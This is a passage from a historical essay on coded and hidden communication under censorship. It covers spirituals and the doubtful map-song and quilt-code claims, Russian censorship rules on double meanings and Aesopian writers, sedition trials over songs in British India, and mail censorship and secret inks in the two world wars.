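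The story is more credible because it comes from Tubman herself, but it was recorded by Bradford, who admired her. Documenting the American South, an online archive, observes that Bradford makes Tubman into a mythic figure, with the courage of Joan of Arc and the spiritual insight of Moses. The encounter at the gate is believable, but Bradford's general statement about how slaves communicated is less so, because she had no direct knowledge of the subject.

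There is also some evidence that Tubman used songs as signals on her later journeys. Samuel Hopkins Adams, a writer who knew her, recalled her saying that a "song of peace" meant all was well and that "Go Down, Moses" meant there was danger and her passengers should hide. Each song had one meaning, which the passengers had to learn beforehand. But very few people could have known this code, and people singing "Go Down, Moses" in Mississippi were almost certainly not thinking of her. As Bresler points out, Tubman rescued about 70 people when nearly four million were enslaved, and most fugitives met no guide until they reached free territory.

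### Why scripture worked as a screen

Slaveholders approved of religious songs because they approved of the version of religion that suited them. Douglass recalls that preachers at St. Michael's taught slaves to obey their masters and to regard running away as an offence against God. But the Bible also contains the story of Moses, in which God frees an enslaved people and drowns the army that pursues them. Higginson found that his soldiers cared most for the books of Moses and for Revelation, which describes the end of the world. When they marched or boarded boats, they sang that "Pharaoh's army" had drowned.

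An owner who objected to this would have had to say who he thought Pharaoh stood for. Phaedrus had used the same defence for his fables. The vocabulary was also hard to ban, because Canaan, the Jordan and the promised land were part of the owner's religion too. There was usually no author to punish either. Higginson asked repeatedly who had composed the spirituals and found only one man, a rower, who admitted to starting a song.

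The innocent meaning of the songs was also sincere. In Loseff's model, the informed reader disregards the permitted content as padding for the censor, but heaven was not padding in the spirituals. Douglass says that others sang the same words sincerely about the next world, and Bresler insists that slaves sang spirituals for their spiritual messages. Many singers probably intended both the innocent and the coded meaning, so a singer who told a suspicious master that the song was about heaven could have been telling the truth.

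Religious wording did not protect the singers in Georgetown. The approval that protected religious songs in ordinary times was weakest when owners were most afraid. The singers sang that they would soon be free, and a war had begun that might free them. The jailers could lock up a few black people over a hymn with few consequences for themselves, and they did not have to prove what "the Lord" meant.

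### Scott's hidden transcript

The political scientist James C. Scott proposed a general theory of such behaviour in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). His "public transcript" is what subordinates and rulers say and do in front of each other, with both sides partly performing. The "hidden transcript" is what subordinates say among themselves, where the rulers can't hear. Scott also describes a middle ground of songs, folktales, rumours and jokes that people use in public, but that have an innocent meaning or no known author.

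Much of the evidence fits these categories. "Many Thousand Go" and the plotters' night meetings belonged to the hidden transcript, while Tubman's farewell and the hymn about Canaan were in the middle ground. Bradford describes slaves in the field or on the road falling silent whenever the Doctor appeared and starting again after he had passed.

Higginson also noticed that his men apparently left out a verse of a song because he was there. They were coming back from guard duty one morning, singing a comic song about a hangman, and the missing verse began by saying that white men enlisted for money. The soldiers were free and armed, and Higginson was on their side, but he was still a white colonel, and a dispute over pay had just begun. This should make readers cautious about his other judgments, including that the spirituals expressed "nothing but patience for this life" and that the Georgetown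 suspicion was unfounded.

The rower's song is harder to classify. It calls the slave driver, who supervised the work, a "second devil" and mentions knocking him down. The rower said that he and his friends made it up while carrying rice, with the driver calling at them. If the driver could hear the words, the song was undisguised defiance.

Scott's theory gives historians good reason to look for hidden meanings in the songs of enslaved people, but it can't show that a particular song had one. A song invented much later, with the kind of resistance Scott describes in mind, would fit the theory just as well as one that enslaved people actually sang.

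### Follow the Drinking Gourd

Harris Braley Parks, a Texas entomologist who collected folklore as a hobby, published the most famous map song in 1928. *"Follow The Drinking Gourd" Is Probably Fakelore* (Powell, 2019) reprints his article. Parks says that in North Carolina in 1912 he heard a black boy sing a verse telling people to "foller the drinkin' gou'd". The boy's grandfather hit him with a cane and told him not to sing it again, saying only that it was bad luck. About a year later, he heard a fisherman in Louisville sing the same verse, but the man refused to discuss it. In Texas in 1918, two young musicians sang Parks a version that began "Foller the Risen Lawd", which they said a travelling preacher had composed.

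An old black man at College Station, Texas, finally explained the song to Parks. Before the Civil War, he said, a sailor with a wooden leg went from plantation to plantation, working as a painter or carpenter and teaching the song to the young men. The next spring, nearly all of them disappeared northwards along a trail the sailor had marked on dead trees and other landmarks with a left foot and a round spot for the peg. The gourd, a hollow shell used to dip water, stood for the Big Dipper, the group of stars that points to the North Star.

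The other verses supposedly describe the route. *What the Lyrics Mean*, a chapter of a website that Bresler devotes to the song, compares them with real geography:

| In the song | Supposed meaning |
|---|---|
| The sun comes back and the first quail calls | Spring, since Alabama quail begin calling in early to mid-April |
| The river bank is a good road | Follow the Tombigbee north from Mobile, Alabama |
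| The river ends between two hills | Its headwaters near Woodall Mountain, Mississippi |
| Another river on the other side | The Tennessee |
| The little river meets the great big one | The Tennessee joins the Ohio at Paducah, Kentucky |

The fit is impressive, but anybody with a map could have produced it in 1928 as easily as in 1858.

Parks's evidence for the route is much weaker than his evidence for the chorus. The man at College Station had known many slaves as a boy, but he did not claim to have met the sailor, and he was not sure where in the South the story took place. Parks got the location from a great-uncle, who supposedly remembered it from the records of the Anti-Slavery Society. The great-uncle also supplied the sailor's name, Peg Leg Joe.

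For *Collection Story*, another chapter of the site, Bresler checked Parks's family history. Parks did have a great-uncle, Harris Cowdry, who was a vice president of the New England Anti-Slavery Society in the 1840s. But Cowdry died in 1875, four years before Parks was born. Anyone else of that generation is very unlikely to have lived long enough to help, and Bresler suspects that Parks added the confirmation to make his story more credible. Without the great-uncle, the lyrics are the only evidence for the route from Mobile.

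Bresler also found no earlier use of "drinking gourd" as a code for the Big Dipper in the newspapers and slave testimonies he searched. Collectors worked extensively in Alabama, where the map begins, but none recorded the song there. According to *Follow the Drinking Gourd* (Bresler, 2008), no other map song from the South survives.

He does not think Parks made everything up. Parks would have had to deceive several colleagues, including the well-known folklorist J. Frank Dobie, and it makes sense that black people in the segregated South did not want to explain a song to a white stranger. The writer Mary Austin may have heard the chorus much earlier. In her 1932 autobiography, she says a black man sang it in Carlinville, Illinois, when she was five or six, which would have been about 1873. But she published this four years after Parks's article, and Carlinville was his home town too, so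 she may have got the words from him. Even a genuine memory would be evidence only for the chorus, which contains no map.

### How the song acquired its message

Most people know a different song from the one Parks printed. In 1947 Lee Hays, a white folk singer and left-wing activist, turned Parks's scrap of melody into a full tune and rewrote the words. *Cultural History*, Bresler's chapter on the later versions, traces what happened next:

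| Year | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Parks's article | The old man "waits" where the rivers meet |
| 1947 | Hays's arrangement | The old man waits "for to carry you to freedom" |
| 1949 | B. A. Botkin's folklore anthology | Parks's text appears with most of his lyrics removed and Hays's song added at the end |
| 1951 | Recording by Hays's group, the Weavers | The song becomes widely known |
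| 1963 | Recording by the New Christy Minstrels | Words based on those of a street singer, John Woodum, with no geography |
| From 1988 | Children's books and a planetarium show | Characters sing Hays's words before the Civil War |

Hays said he had learned part of the song as a child from his black nurse, Aunty Laura, but his biographer warned Bresler that Hays was a "fabulist". Hays wrote the line about carrying people to freedom about eighty years after slavery ended. Later songbooks mostly reprint his version, and most call it traditional.

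The line would also have revealed the song's meaning to any overseer. Hays was writing for people who admired the escapes and had no slaveholder to fear, so he could state what a coded song would have had to hide.

### Why a map song would have been a bad idea

Kelley (2008), in *Song, Story, or History*, challenges the general claim that slaves used specific songs to help them escape, and objects to the widespread use of these songs in schools. Bresler's strongest objection, in *The Song as History*, is that if thousands of people had escaped by following the song, as the planetarium show claims, slaveholders and patrols would have noticed and closed the route. The Underground Railroad, the loose network that helped fugitives, depended on small groups who knew little about one another and changed their plans as they went. A fixed route in a song that children could pick up would have removed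 both protections.

Douglass made much the same point in 1855, when people were still escaping from slavery. He refused to publish how he had got away, and complained that some abolitionists talked so openly that they were running an "Upper-ground Railroad". He thought a thousand people a year might have escaped as Henry Box Brown did, by having themselves shipped north in crates, if Brown's method had not been publicized. After newspapers reported that a man had escaped by clinging to the outside of a steamer, slaveholders began having steamers watched.

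The destination was a poor choice as well. Southern Illinois, across the river from Paducah, had many settlers who sympathised with slavery and few free black people who could hide a fugitive. Bresler estimates how many people from Alabama crossed there. He starts with 800 escapes a year through Kentucky, the top of a range given by the historian J. Blaine Hudson, and assumes that 5 percent of the fugitives came from Alabama and that 5 percent of those crossed at Paducah:

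**800 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2 people a year**

Both percentages are Bresler's own guesses, and the second depends on there being no special trail to Paducah, which is the point in dispute. The calculation makes "thousands" very hard to believe, but it can't rule out a sailor who taught a song on a few plantations and left before anyone grew suspicious. Even then, the sudden disappearance of nearly all the young men from those plantations should have left some trace, and nobody has found one.

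### The quilt code

The claim about quilts is newer and has even less support. In *Hidden in Plain View* (1998), Jacqueline Tobin and Raymond Dobard reported a story that Ozella McDaniel, a descendant of slaves, said her family had passed down. According to *Did Quilts Hold Codes to the Underground Railroad?* (Ives, 2004), the story was that a plantation seamstress hung up ten quilts one at a time. A wrench pattern was the signal to gather tools and prepare, a wagon wheel to pack, a bear's paw to go north over the Appalachian Mountains, and tumbling blocks to set off.

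The historian Giles Wright objected that neither the nineteenth-century slave narratives nor the 1930s interviews with former slaves mention a quilt code. None of the original quilts survives. Dobard replied that nobody would write down a secret that might fall into the wrong hands, and that people used quilts until they wore out.

The need for secrecy could reasonably explain why people didn't mention coded songs before 1865, although they also wouldn't have mentioned them if no code had existed. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for silence after emancipation, when fugitives were no longer in danger and people could talk. Douglass kept his method of escape secret in 1855 but published it after slavery ended. He had travelled by train and boat, using a sailor's papers borrowed from a friend.

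## Imperial censorship in Russia and British India, 1804 to 1917

Unlike the slaveholders who punished songs, Russian censors had a written rule on how to interpret what they reviewed, and the government rewrote it twice in twenty-four years. Each version covered how a censor should treat a passage with two meanings when only one was permitted.

### Three rules for a double meaning

Alexander I signed Russia's first censorship statute in July 1804. It required every book to be approved before printing, usually by a committee of university scholars. Article 21 of *Censur-Reglement* (1804), the certified German translation printed in Dorpat, required censors to show reasonable leniency and avoid biased interpretations. Under this article, it was better to read a doubtful passage with two meanings in the way most favourable to the author than to hold him responsible for the other meaning.

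Article 15 gave censors a reason to be stricter than that, because it made them personally liable for approving anything against religion, the state, morality or a citizen's honour. No article penalised them for banning too much, although an author could complain to the education authorities.

Article 16 helped writers, though its drafters may not have noticed. A censor could not rewrite a manuscript himself, but had to mark the offending passages and send it back for the author to change or drop them. If a manuscript came back with one hint marked and three others untouched, the writer learned something about what that censor could see.

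In 1820 the poet Kondraty Ryleev got "To the Favourite", an attack on a wicked minister, past the censors. He published it as an imitation of a satire by the Roman poet Persius, who had written no such satire. Readers recognised the minister as Alexei Arakcheev, the emperor's most powerful adviser, but Arakcheev left Ryleev alone. Contemporaries thought he did not want to acknowledge publicly that the poem was about him, the same embarrassment Phaedrus had counted on.

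Nicholas I came to the throne in December 1825 and immediately had to put down a revolt by army officers, the Decembrists. Six months later he approved a new censorship statute by his education minister, Admiral Alexander Shishkov. According to Presidential Library's *1826 Censorship Statute approved*, it had 230 sections, was five times as long as the first statute, and became known as the "iron statute". One paragraph, which the library numbers 115, reversed the old rule by forbidding censors to pass anything with a double meaning if either meaning broke the regulations.

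Almost any text can fail that test. Loseff repeats a saying of the time that under this statute even the Lord's Prayer might count as revolutionary. Amazed contemporaries also said that Shishkov had in effect banned all Greek and Roman history and Nikolai Karamzin's official history of Russia. They probably meant that the wording allowed such a ban, since Karamzin's volumes had been on sale for years. The only philosophy books the statute permitted were textbooks.

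The iron statute also required writers to correct bad grammar and impure Russian before a censor could approve their work. In Loseff's model, forbidden content gets through because the censor doesn't care about clumsy writing, so this clause made evasion even harder. But Shishkov, a well-known campaigner for pure Russian, was probably thinking of style.

The statute lasted less than two years. Presidential Library's *Censorial Statute of 1828 approved* lists the members of the commission that replaced it, who included Alexander Benckendorff, the head of the political police. Censors now had to judge by the explicit meaning of the words, without any arbitrary interpretation, and to ignore an author's style and literary mistakes. This differs slightly from the rule of 1804. Taken strictly, the three rules give these results:

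| Statute | Harmless plain sense, possible forbidden hint | Forbidden plain sense, possible innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | Pass | Pass |
| 1826 | Ban | Ban |
| 1828 | Pass | Ban |

The middle column covers both deliberate hints and innocent sentences that a suspicious reader could take for hints. A censor working only from the text often can't tell them apart. Suppose censors receive 1,000 such sentences, 50 of them deliberate hints. Under the 1826 rule they would block all 50 hints and the 950 innocent sentences, while under the other two rules they would block none. Nobody recorded the real numbers, but the choice of rule determines whether censors block innocent sentences or let hints through.

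The rule of 1828 was less generous in practice than on paper. Censors also had to consider the "spirit" of a book and its author's apparent intention, and they were still held responsible for their mistakes. In 1836 a Moscow magazine printed a letter in which Pyotr Chaadaev declared that Russia had contributed nothing to civilization. According to the preface to Pavel Reifman's lectures on Russian censorship (2014), the censor, A. V. Boldyrev, approved the letter while playing cards, and the emperor dismissed him without a pension. Chaadaev had hidden nothing, so Boldyrev had simply been inattentive, but other censors could see that he was punished for it.

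The government could also punish writers for work that a censor had approved. In 1848, alarmed by revolutions elsewhere in Europe, officials went back over recent magazines and found a story by Mikhail Saltykov, a 22-year-old civil servant who later added the pen name Shchedrin. In the story, a poor man dreams of a pyramid of human beings, with himself crushed at the bottom. The government exiled Saltykov to the provincial town of Vyatka for more than seven years.

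### Punishment after publication

The 1828 statute remained the censors' guide until the 1860s. In 1863 the government moved censorship from the education ministry to the interior ministry, and in April 1865 it freed longer books and many periodicals in St Petersburg and Moscow from approval before printing. The interior minister could instead warn a periodical and suspend it after the third warning. Reifman calls this punitive rather than preliminary censorship. His epigraph is a quatrain in which the poet Aleksei Zhemchuzhnikov tells the departed censor that his hand no longer rises to strike things out, but that his spirit is with us and nobody can doubt its immortality.

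Writers gained some freedom, because a hint could now reach subscribers before any official had read it. But they no longer got back a marked manuscript showing what the censor objected to. Censors had cut passages or banned books, but a minister could close a magazine and put its whole staff out of work, so editors had good reason to make the cuts themselves.

The minister could issue a warning without proving a hidden meaning in court. In 1872 the government also allowed the Committee of Ministers to ban books without a trial.

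### Saltykov-Shchedrin and the year 1825

Saltykov-Shchedrin published *The History of a Town* in a magazine in 1869 and 1870, under the new system. He presents it as the chronicle of a town called Glupov (roughly "Stupidville"), compiled by the town's archivists and found by a modern editor. One of the town's governors has a mechanical organ in his head that plays two short threats.

The organ is a joke that any censor would notice, but a sentence in the editor's foreword is much easier to miss. The editor says that four archivists kept the chronicle from 1731 to 1825, and adds that in 1825 literary activity apparently ceased to be possible even for archivists.

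On the surface this is a dull note about a manuscript. The marker is the word "even", which implies that other people had already had to stop writing. An attentive reader will wonder who they were and what stopped them. Educated Russians knew that the Decembrist revolt and Nicholas's accession both happened in 1825, and many remembered the iron statute that followed. From the date they could work out that Nicholas's government had made it impossible to write. The sentence names no emperor or law, and the date has an innocent explanation, since a chronicle must end in some year.

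A censor would have had to ban this sentence under the rule of 1826 and pass it under the rule of 1828. Under the system of 1865, a minister would have decided whether one line in a foreword was worth a warning. Saltykov-Shchedrin survived in this way for years, but in 1884 the government closed *Notes of the Fatherland*, the magazine he edited. By then the ministers objected to the magazine as a whole, so they did not need to decode any particular sentence.

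Loseff quotes him complaining that writing in Aesopian language was difficult, draining and "almost unseemly", but also insisting that it made his intentions public rather than obscuring them. After a revolutionary shot at Alexander II in 1879, he remarked that literature was going from merely Aesopian to doubly Aesopian.

### How a prisoner's novel got into print

The tsarist censors' most famous failure was allowing the publication of *What Is to Be Done?*, a novel by the radical critic Nikolai Chernyshevsky. He wrote it in prison, in the Peter and Paul Fortress in St Petersburg, while officials were investigating him for subversion. His magazine, *The Contemporary*, printed it in three issues in the spring of 1863, and it became a handbook for several generations of revolutionaries.

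On the surface, Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?* is about a young woman who escapes an unwanted marriage, sets up a sewing cooperative and falls in love with her husband's best friend. Chernyshevsky never calls anyone in it a revolutionary. He introduces a man named Rakhmetov, who trains his body and sleeps on nails, then tells the reader that Rakhmetov has no important part in the plot, which leaves the reader to ask what he is training for. In the heroine's dream of a happy future society, Chernyshevsky puts rows of dots in place of a numbered section where he might have explained how people got there, and readers inferred that the missing step was a revolution.

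Historians usually blame the division of labour between two sets of officials. The investigators read the manuscript first, looking for evidence for their case, and found none in a love story. The magazine's censor then saw that they had let it out of the fortress and took this as approval. Each office relied on a check that the other had not made. The transfer of censorship to a new ministry that same year probably made matters worse.

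A less common explanation is that officials thought the novel so badly written that it would discredit its author. If so, they made the mistake Loseff's model describes and took the dangerous material for noise. But the government dismissed the censor and banned the novel, which is easier to explain if its publication was a blunder. The ban lasted until the revolution of 1905, and until then readers passed around copies of the magazine and handwritten versions.

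### Did implication strengthen the language?

Russian writers argued for decades over whether this way of writing was an achievement or a disgrace. Alexander Herzen, a radical who lived in exile, made the best case for it. In the passage Loseff quotes, Herzen says that censorship teaches a writer to control his words and that "implication increases the power of language". He argues that a thought held back has more meaning concentrated in it, and that a reader who has to put the thought into words himself is more likely to be persuaded.

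Herzen offers no evidence that readers changed their minds. He adds that the hidden word is always clear to those who care to understand, and those readers were probably half convinced already. He also ran an uncensored Russian press in London, so he avoided the discipline he praised.

Two conservative critics thought the practice servile. Ivan Aksakov, a nationalist, described writers smuggling their thoughts past the censor like contraband. Vasily Rozanov, a religious essayist, blamed the cowardice of the intelligentsia and compared Aesopian language to "giving the finger up one's sleeve", meaning that a hidden insult lets a person feel brave without taking a risk. This is fair to some writers, but not to Chernyshevsky, who was sent to Siberia for years of hard labour.

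Vladimir Lenin's contempt for Aesopian language was more practical, because he wanted a party press that stated its programme openly. In November 1905, just after the tsar promised freedom of the press, he celebrated the end of the "accursed days of Aesopian talk" and of "slavish language". Loseff misdates this to 1912. But Lenin also praised Chernyshevsky for getting the idea of a peasant revolution past the censors. He objected to being forced to write this way, though he did it himself when he had to.

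In 1916 Lenin wrote *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism* for legal publication in Russia. After the tsar fell in 1917, he added a preface in which he complained again about "accursed Aesopian language". He had used Japan and Korea to illustrate the annexation of foreign territory, and he now told readers to replace Japan with Russia, and Korea with Finland, Poland and other lands under Russian rule. This is unusually good evidence of a hidden meaning, because the author explained it himself within about a year, when he no longer had to fear a tsarist censor. It also shows that an Aesopian text could lose some of its meaning, since Lenin evidently doubted that all his readers had made the substitution without help.

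Some critics argued about the quality of Aesopian writing rather than the courage of its writers. Dmitry Pisarev, a radical, thought that Saltykov-Shchedrin's humour would fall flat without his tricks with language. Alexander Skabichevsky predicted that the satire would become "the property of archeology" once the officials it mocked had gone. Yet readers still enjoyed its wit in the 1880s and 1890s, when many of its targets were out of date. In 1906, when censorship was relaxed, the satirist A. Krasny asked in verse why the muse had stopped singing now that there was no hangman.

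In *Truth Disguised as Lies*, Larson (2021) argues against reading the phrase "language of slaves" as a term of contempt. In the ancient *Life of Aesop*, the enslaved hero begins as a mute, gains speech and advises kings before corrupt authorities execute him. Larson argues that Saltykov-Shchedrin identified with this figure and connected censorship with serfdom. On this reading, he called his way of writing slavish to accuse the people who had made it necessary. This fits his sketches well, although he could also have meant the insult for himself.

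### The Shchedrin dictionary

Mikhail Olminsky's *Shchedrin Dictionary* came out in Moscow in 1937. Olminsky had also advised later readers to read Saltykov-Shchedrin's work with someone who knew the past, because it was full of references to forgotten events.

A dictionary can explain some of the vocabulary. Saltykov-Shchedrin called provincial governors "pompadours", after the mistress of Louis XV, so often that the word's meaning became as fixed as that of "shah" in *Satyricon*. The parts of his language that were easiest to put in a dictionary therefore hid the least. Nekrasov's poem dated 1861 and the sentence about the archivists have no coded word to look up.

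Olminsky also believed that the writer put phrases and whole conversations into French to hide them from the censors. Loseff mocks this idea because tsarist censors knew French. The mistake is typical of someone who treats Aesopian language as a cipher and so looks for words the censor could not read, when in fact the censor could read them all.

According to Loseff, Soviet scholars nevertheless used the cipher approach for a long time, including some who were otherwise subtle readers. Kornei Chukovsky did better with a novel by Vasily Sleptsov, another writer of the 1860s. He examined how the novel's hints worked together and checked them against the politics of the years when it came out. This method takes much longer than looking up a word, and the reader can still be wrong.

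### Sixteen columns in Calcutta

British India had no censors to check most books before publication, so it had no rule for reading double meanings at that stage. The book historian Robert Darnton described the system in a 2001 essay for The New York Review of Books and in *Censors at Work* (2014), which compares it with censorship in royal France and communist East Germany. After the revolt of 1857–58, British officials set out to learn more about the people they ruled. An 1867 act required publishers to register every book, and provincial officials listed the books in printed catalogues that circulated only within the government. The officials recorded about 200,000 titles between 1868 and 1905.

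William Lawler, who compiled the Bengal catalogue in 1879, used the last of its sixteen columns, which was for remarks, to summarize plots and point out their politics. In an epic about a man rescuing his wife from a wicked ruler, he noted that between pages 50 and 55 the poet digresses to lament Bengal's subjection to foreigners and predict its freedom. Lawler had found the kind of digression in which a Russian writer might hide a message, but nobody prosecuted the poet. Indian librarians took over the work later that year and were just as watchful. One of them, Chunder Nath Bose, called the language of another work "almost seditious".

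The compilers may have missed a lot in other books. They described one as "a piece of incoherent and unintelligible writing" and said another contained verses on "time, hope, rich men, the quail and cocoanuts". These may have been ordinary poems, but a hint would have looked the same to someone who did not catch it.

Darnton calls this a regime of surveillance without punishment, though the theatre was an exception. In March 1876, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, police raided a Calcutta company that was performing *The Police of Pigs and Sheep*. The title played on the names of the city's police commissioner, Sir Stuart Hogg, and his assistant, a Mr Lamb.

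The general tolerance ended after 1905, when the British divided Bengal into two provinces. Bengali nationalists responded with boycotts, and a few later turned to bombs. Officials who had catalogued patriotic laments for decades now wanted to suppress them. They banned a cheap Urdu edition of a history of the East India Company, although the history dated from 1838 and was available in public libraries. The advocate-general said that what had once been innocent "is today dangerous". The government's lawyers did not dispute the book's accuracy, but argued that an unsophisticated reader might apply its old criticisms to the present government.

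Some authors could hardly have foreseen the change. In October 1908, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, James O'Grady MP asked about a lawyer and his son who were under arrest for a seditious booklet. He said schools had been using it as a textbook for two years, but the minister had no information.

### Proving what a song meant

The Indian Penal Code defined sedition as exciting "disaffection" towards the government, and from 1898 disaffection expressly included disloyalty and all feelings of enmity. In May 1909, Swadeshabhimani, a newspaper in southern India, cited a parliamentary report of 58 sedition cases since 1907. Darnton finds that most authors who came to trial went to prison, usually for one to six years.

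A poem from a Bengali literary review of 1910 shows how prosecutors had to interpret allegory. In the court's translation, no heavenly flowers remain in the gardens of paradise "under the stamp of Asur's feet", and the goddess Indrani suffers in beggar's clothes. The magistrate said anyone with an elementary knowledge of Hindu mythology could understand the poem. Indrani was Mother India, the garden was the country the British had ruined, and the Asur, or demons, were the British.

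The defence lawyer answered with dictionaries and ordinary witnesses. He argued that "Asur" meant the forces of darkness and could not refer to Englishmen, who were not dark. The prosecutor replied that darkness doesn't have feet. The defence lawyer also said that English poets had attacked tyranny more fiercely and that Indian children read them at school. If the court banned allusions to mythology, he argued, nothing would remain of Bengali literature.

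The prosecutor was right about the feet, but they didn't prove that the demons stood for the British. The judge relied more on the poem's date. It followed attacks on British officials, and he held that it would be meaningless unless the demons were British. This assumes that a poem about gods and demons needs a political meaning, though such figures were common in the literature. Still, with the attacks so recent, many readers may well have taken it as he did. He sentenced the editor to two years, and the author received the same sentence when the police found him.

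Mukunda Lal Das was harder to catch because he performed his work. He led a troupe that travelled by boat through the Ganges delta and played to villagers, many of whom could not read. In 1907 the troupe toured for nine months with *Matri Puja*, an adaptation of a myth about a war between gods and demons. The publisher had registered the play in the official catalogue without trouble. In 1908 the keeper of that catalogue testified that the play was a "seditious allegory" about the leaders of the government, and the authorities banned it.

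On stage, Das mocked local officials and even the king-emperor in improvised lines that no printed text would have contained. When one district banned his performances, he moved to the next. He gave 168 performances before the police arrested him.

The prosecutor concentrated on a hit from Das's printed songbook. In the official translation, the singer tells an Indian clerk that a "white devil" sits on his shoulders and a white rat has destroyed the rice in his granary. The song ends with the clerk's head under the boots of foreigners, who have ruined his honour and carried off his riches. The defence translated the last line differently, as advice to go into business because only businessmen got rewards these days. The lawyers argued about a pronoun, a grammatical case and some Sanskrit roots. Even if the defence had the grammar right, the white devil and the white rat clearly meant the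 British. Das went to prison for two years.

The government could have locked him up without a trial. Darnton thinks that the British needed the trials to convince Indians, and above all themselves, that they ruled by law. But to prove a hidden meaning, a prosecutor has to state it. While the interpretations stayed in column sixteen, only officials saw them. In court, a translator put the song into plain English, a lawyer explained who the rat was, and a judge confirmed it. A singer could claim that he had meant only a rat, but the verdict put the British government's authority behind the reading that the rat was British.

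The court's explanation also reached people who had never heard the song. When an earlier court sent a wandering singer to a Burmese prison for seven years, John Morley, the minister for India in London, telegraphed to ask whether the lyrics deserved it. One exhibit was a prayer to an elephant-headed god to place a banner in the hands of the Aryans, and another song compared Morley to a bitter vegetable. Swadeshabhimani told readers at the other end of India that the police had searched Das's house again and confiscated two songs. The Indian Law Reports printed the record of the 1897 case in which a Bombay court convicted the nationalist editor Bal Gangadhar Tilak of sedition, and Indian History Collective's *Queen Empress vs Bal Gangadhar Tilak* drew on that printed record more than a century later.

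## Wartime control of letters and cables, 1914 to 1945

In British India, prosecutors had to explain a song in court before a judge would punish the singer, but wartime censors could stop a letter because it looked odd, without having to tell the sender why. The American rules of 1943 warned that people sent messages abroad at their own risk, and that a censor could suppress or delay any of them without notice.

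War also changed what censors looked for. Book censors tried to keep ideas from the public, but a spy's letter might be meant for only one reader and concern one ship. The spy and that reader could agree on a code or secret ink beforehand, so most hidden writing of this period was steganography rather than Aesopian language. Hidden messages were extremely rare, and censors had to look for them among millions of ordinary letters.

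### Sorting the mail

According to Fiset's *Return to Sender* (2001), the British developed the first systematic mail censorship of the twentieth century during the Boer War of 1899–1902. They expanded it in the First World War and taught it to the Americans. When the British department closed in 1919, "Code Duel with Enemy", a report in New Zealand's *Taihape Daily Times*, put the department's work at 300,000 to 400,000 letters a day.

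In the Second World War, British censorship staff began by sampling the mail. British Online Archives' *Censorship policy and practice during the Second World War* describes how examiners received letters in bundles of twelve, checked each address and opened the envelope with a paper knife. They then assessed the letter, flagged it if necessary and passed it on. Under their handbook's rules, they could not discuss the work outside the rooms where they did it.

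The United States built its system in a few months. President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941, twelve days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and put Byron Price, an editor at the Associated Press, in charge. Price thought nobody who liked censorship should be allowed to practise it. The order appointing him gave him "absolute discretion" over international communications.

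In September 1942, the peak month in Fiset's account, more than 10,000 civil servants were opening and examining nearly a million pieces of mail a week. McDaniel (1972), in *The War on Words*, a thesis based partly on interviews with former officials, gives a figure of over a million letters a day, but he is counting letters that passed through the stations and says censors did not read them all. Examiners in a unit for prisoners' mail each handled a little over fifty letters a day. At that rate, reading a million letters a day would have taken almost 20,000 people, and the whole Office had 14,462 employees at its largest. Fiset's weekly figure is therefore the better estimate of how much mail the censors read. The usual figure for cables, about 350,000 a week, is harder to trace to a good source.

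Before opening an envelope, American censors checked its addresses against a watch list, which by one estimate held 75,000 to 100,000 names. They also learned to spot unusual handwriting, because a spy could easily change his return address. Letters in foreign languages went to translators, who together covered more than a hundred languages. McDaniel mentions staff who could read Hindustani in Braille, and Japanese in the Roman spelling that Portuguese missionaries had devised.

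Letters in Japanese caused more trouble because few people could be hired to read them. Most fluent speakers in the United States were immigrants, whom the law now classed as enemy aliens and barred from the job, and few of their American-born children could read the language. The government instead hired Korean residents who had learned Japanese under Japan's occupation of their country. At Fort Missoula, an internment camp in Montana, bundles of unread letters nearly reached the ceiling of a storeroom before a Japanese-language censor arrived in January 1942. One internee began a letter by explaining that he was writing in English because the Japanese-language censor was away again.

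Watch lists could also harm people who were not spies. Vivien Kellems, a Connecticut manufacturer, wrote affectionate letters to a German in Buenos Aires whose mail the censors were watching. She also loudly criticized Roosevelt's taxes, and in 1944 she announced that she would refuse to pay part of hers. A congressman and a newspaper columnist then quoted her letters in public. The Office had sent copies of the letters to British censors, the State Department and the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. A Senate committee investigated but never found out who had leaked them.

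### Inks, codes and specialist readers

Ordinary examiners had hardly more than a week's training, so they passed suspicious letters to specialists. The laboratory looked for secret ink. Spies often wrote in milk, vinegar, fruit juice or urine, because these were easy to get and a collection of chemicals would have attracted attention. Heat made the writing visible, while more sophisticated inks needed a second chemical to reveal them. Some internees hid messages on the backs of postage stamps, or steamed an envelope open, wrote on the inside and glued it back together.

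The laboratory in Washington had chemical and X-ray tests for all this, but it could examine only a small sample of the mail or, at most, everything written by a few people. It also kept finding messages from children, such as ten-year-old boys who wrote club secrets in lemon juice. A chemical test could not show whether the writer was a child or a spy, so agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate each case, and they often ended up explaining the law to the child's parents.

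Code specialists received a similar mixture. M.I.8, the American code bureau of the First World War, reported reading almost 11,000 messages in 579 systems in eighteen months, according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense. It also reported receiving an "enormous number" of personal codes and ciphers from postal censors. The report's probable author, Herbert Yardley, ran the bureau and was trying to save it from closure, so he had a reason to make it sound busy.

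Instructors also tried to teach examiners what a code looked like. *Hidden messages in a letter, a map and a fashion drawing* (2016) reproduces a letter of 1914 from a censorship manual. According to the manual, an odd break in the word "goes" should have made the examiner suspicious. The manual also gives the hidden message, an instruction to take the centre word and then the first and last of each line in future. The article's author had the letter and the answer but still could not work out how the code produced it. An examiner who was short of time and didn't have the answer could reasonably have missed the message.

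Censors could sometimes spot something suspicious without any skill with codes. A firm in the United States wrote to one in Sweden about a shipment of steel drills, with instructions to dip them in acid on arrival. A postal censor found the instructions odd. The drills turned out to be hollow and full of industrial diamonds, with bronze plugs that the acid would dissolve.

An address could also give a spy away before anyone looked at the text. Ernest Lehmitz, a German agent, ran a boarding house for sailors on Staten Island. In February 1942, censors opened one of his letters because it was going to a suspicious address in Spain, and found invisible writing. They watched for more letters from the false names he used, and the FBI matched the handwriting to a baggage declaration he had made as a passenger from Portugal. Lehmitz was sentenced to thirty years in prison. In a May 1945 memo on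 three years of intercepted letters from enemy agents, Pierce (1945) concluded that recognising them had depended on many factors besides chemical tests.

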